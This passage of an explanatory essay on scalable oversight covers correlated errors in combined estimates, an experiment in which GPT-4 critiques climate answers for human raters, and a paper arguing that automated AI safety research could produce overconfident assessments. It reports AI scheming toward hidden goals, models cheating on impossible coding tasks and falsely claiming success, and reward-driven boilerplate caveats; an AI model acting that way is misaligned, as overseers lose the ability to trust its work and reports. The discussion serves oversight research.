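- global warming per tonne of CO2
- local warming for each degree of global warming
- ice lost for each degree of local warming
- sea-level rise per tonne of lost ice

Each of the five numbers has a typical error of 10%. When numbers are multiplied, their small percentage errors roughly add up. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the typical error of the result is about 22% (10% × √5). If the errors all move together, it is about 50% (10% × 5). More exactly, five numbers that are all 10% too high give a result 61% too high (1.1⁵ = 1.61), and five that are all 10% too low give a result 41% too low.

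For a correlation r between any two of the errors, the typical error of the result is approximately:

10% × √(5(1 + 4r))

A correlation of 0.25 gives 32%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 39%. A rater could correctly approve all five numbers as accurate to within about 10% and still be far too confident in the result, because knowing how accurate each estimate is does not show how correlated their errors are.

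The errors might be correlated because all five estimates come from climate models with the same weakness, or because one language model chose them and tends to pick moderate values. Errors can also cancel out, as they did in Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped invent debate, argue that current methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine judgments with correlated errors.

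### Climate answers and an AI critic

Bulian and colleagues tested a simple way to help raters, which they compare to a debate with a single reply. They collected 300 questions about climate change from popular Google searches, Wikipedia articles and a list of climate myths. Seven language models answered in short paragraphs. GPT-4 then criticised each answer and, when the criticism concerned substance such as accuracy, quoted Wikipedia passages to support it. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The raters had at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field and had passed an admission test.

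The models date from 2023, so their scores matter less now than the effect of the help. The table shows average ratings of GPT-4's answers.

| Quality | Raters who never had AI help | Raters who had help in earlier studies only | Raters with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

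Raters who saw GPT-4's criticism gave much lower scores. This could mean that they noticed real problems or that the criticism led them to find fault where there was none. To find out which, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers that each contained a particular flaw. Without help, at least two of the three raters identified the flaw in 18 of the 30 answers (60%). With help, at least two identified it in 23 (77%).

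That is encouraging, but the difference is only five answers. Even if help never caused a majority to miss a flaw it would otherwise have found, a standard test would give p = 0.06. The researchers also don't report how often raters saw problems in flawless answers, though they acknowledge that the AI critic could convince people of false problems. Raters gave higher scores when they considered the criticism unhelpful, which suggests that they didn't follow it blindly. However, someone who has already decided that an answer is good will find criticism of it unhelpful.

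The experiment also shows that different checks on reasoning can give different results. Raters judged whether Wikipedia passages supported the main claims in GPT-4's answers, and these judgments had almost no correlation (0.03) with their accuracy ratings. One answer about the climate's sensitivity to CO2 received 4.7 for accuracy although the passages supported none of its main claims. Another answer had full support but scored 1.6 for completeness, which is possible because checking an answer's claims against a source doesn't show what the answer left out.

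Checking whether an answer expresses uncertainty may be especially useful for long-range questions, because a rater can do it without knowing the outcome. In about 77% of their ratings of GPT-4's answers, raters with AI help said the answer was missing a statement of uncertainty. But if developers reward answers for including a caveat, a model can learn to put the same one on every answer, even when scientists are sure.

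Bulian and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the answers. Like the human raters, it gave lower ratings when shown the criticism, and its average rating for the accuracy of its own answers fell from 4.95 to 4.13. It rated OpenAI's models higher than people did. GPT-4 is itself an OpenAI model, so replacing human raters with a model may add a bias in favour of similar models.

The experiment compared answers with current knowledge, mostly from Wikipedia. It didn't test whether help improves ratings of forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows. Bulian and colleagues say other early studies of short debates had mixed results. The deliberation experiment discussed earlier doesn't answer the question, because its outcomes were available within a year and no human judge had to choose a winner.

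### The errors that reviewers approve

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to plans to automate AI safety research. AI agents would study whether the next generation of agents is safe. Researchers would combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not covertly pursuing a hidden goal ("scheming"). If that probability is high enough, developers would deploy those agents and have them help assess the generation after that.

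The paper argues that this could fail even if none of the research agents is scheming. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how strong it is. An overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

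Human review reduces the number of errors, but a larger share of the errors that remain are subtle. Suppose an AI system produces 100 flawed pieces of research, 80 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. They would approve 8 pieces with obvious flaws and 18 with subtle ones, so the subtle share of flawed pieces would rise from 20% to 69%. A second, identical review would leave about 17 flawed pieces, 95% of them subtle. Training the system on reviewers' approval would increase that share further.

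Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to notice than people's. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would show the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents can also produce far more work than people can review carefully. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the researchers warn that this may change as the tasks get harder to check.

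Combining the findings could cause a serious error even if every study is sound. Suppose that a safe system passes a type of test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. An evaluator initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and it then passes ten of these tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests rely on a false assumption, in which case an unsafe system would pass as often as a safe one. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 1 in 21, and more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

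### How much feedback safety research can get

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has progressed even though reviewers miss some of human researchers' errors, but they say it progressed because later results exposed those errors. Their claim that AI errors will be harder to catch is a prediction. They support it with plausible reasons but no direct comparison of how often reviewers miss errors in similar work by people and by AI systems.

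Another reply is that much safety research has measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The comparison group was 28 people, each of whom had at least a year of technical AI safety experience and had written a paper on the relevant failure. Such automated work can be useful now, before the harder problem is solved. But the paper acknowledges that its measurements are only proxies for how a model will behave in use and, citing the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, that its results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

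Researchers can also get feedback from problems that are hard for the judge but not for everyone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help with questions that experts can answer, and testing agents on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended. Climate researchers could test debate in a similar way by asking judges without climate training to settle disputes about old sea-level projections. The judges wouldn't see the later measurements, which researchers would use to check whether debate led them to the better projection. If debate failed this test, developers would have little reason to rely on it for projections for 2100. If it passed, they would still have to assume that it works on disputes about ice that measurements haven't yet settled.

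The difficulty of combining related evidence can also be partly addressed. An evaluator who doesn't know how closely five errors are related can assume that they all move together and report a typical error of 50% instead of 22%. This protects against overconfidence but makes the forecast less precise. Bowkis and colleagues mention a more exact approach from engineering, which uses a Bayesian belief network (a diagram of linked probabilities) to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Both approaches need a realistic estimate of the error in each piece of evidence, and neither can account for a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

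Evaluators can also measure what reviewers miss by planting errors for them to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A researcher could take a careful sea-level assessment, halve the contribution from ice sheets, adjust the total to match and count how many raters notice. Comparing the results with and without an AI critic would show whether the critic helps raters notice that kind of error. A few hundred trials would give a much clearer answer than the 30 that Bulian and colleagues ran. The results would apply only to the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.
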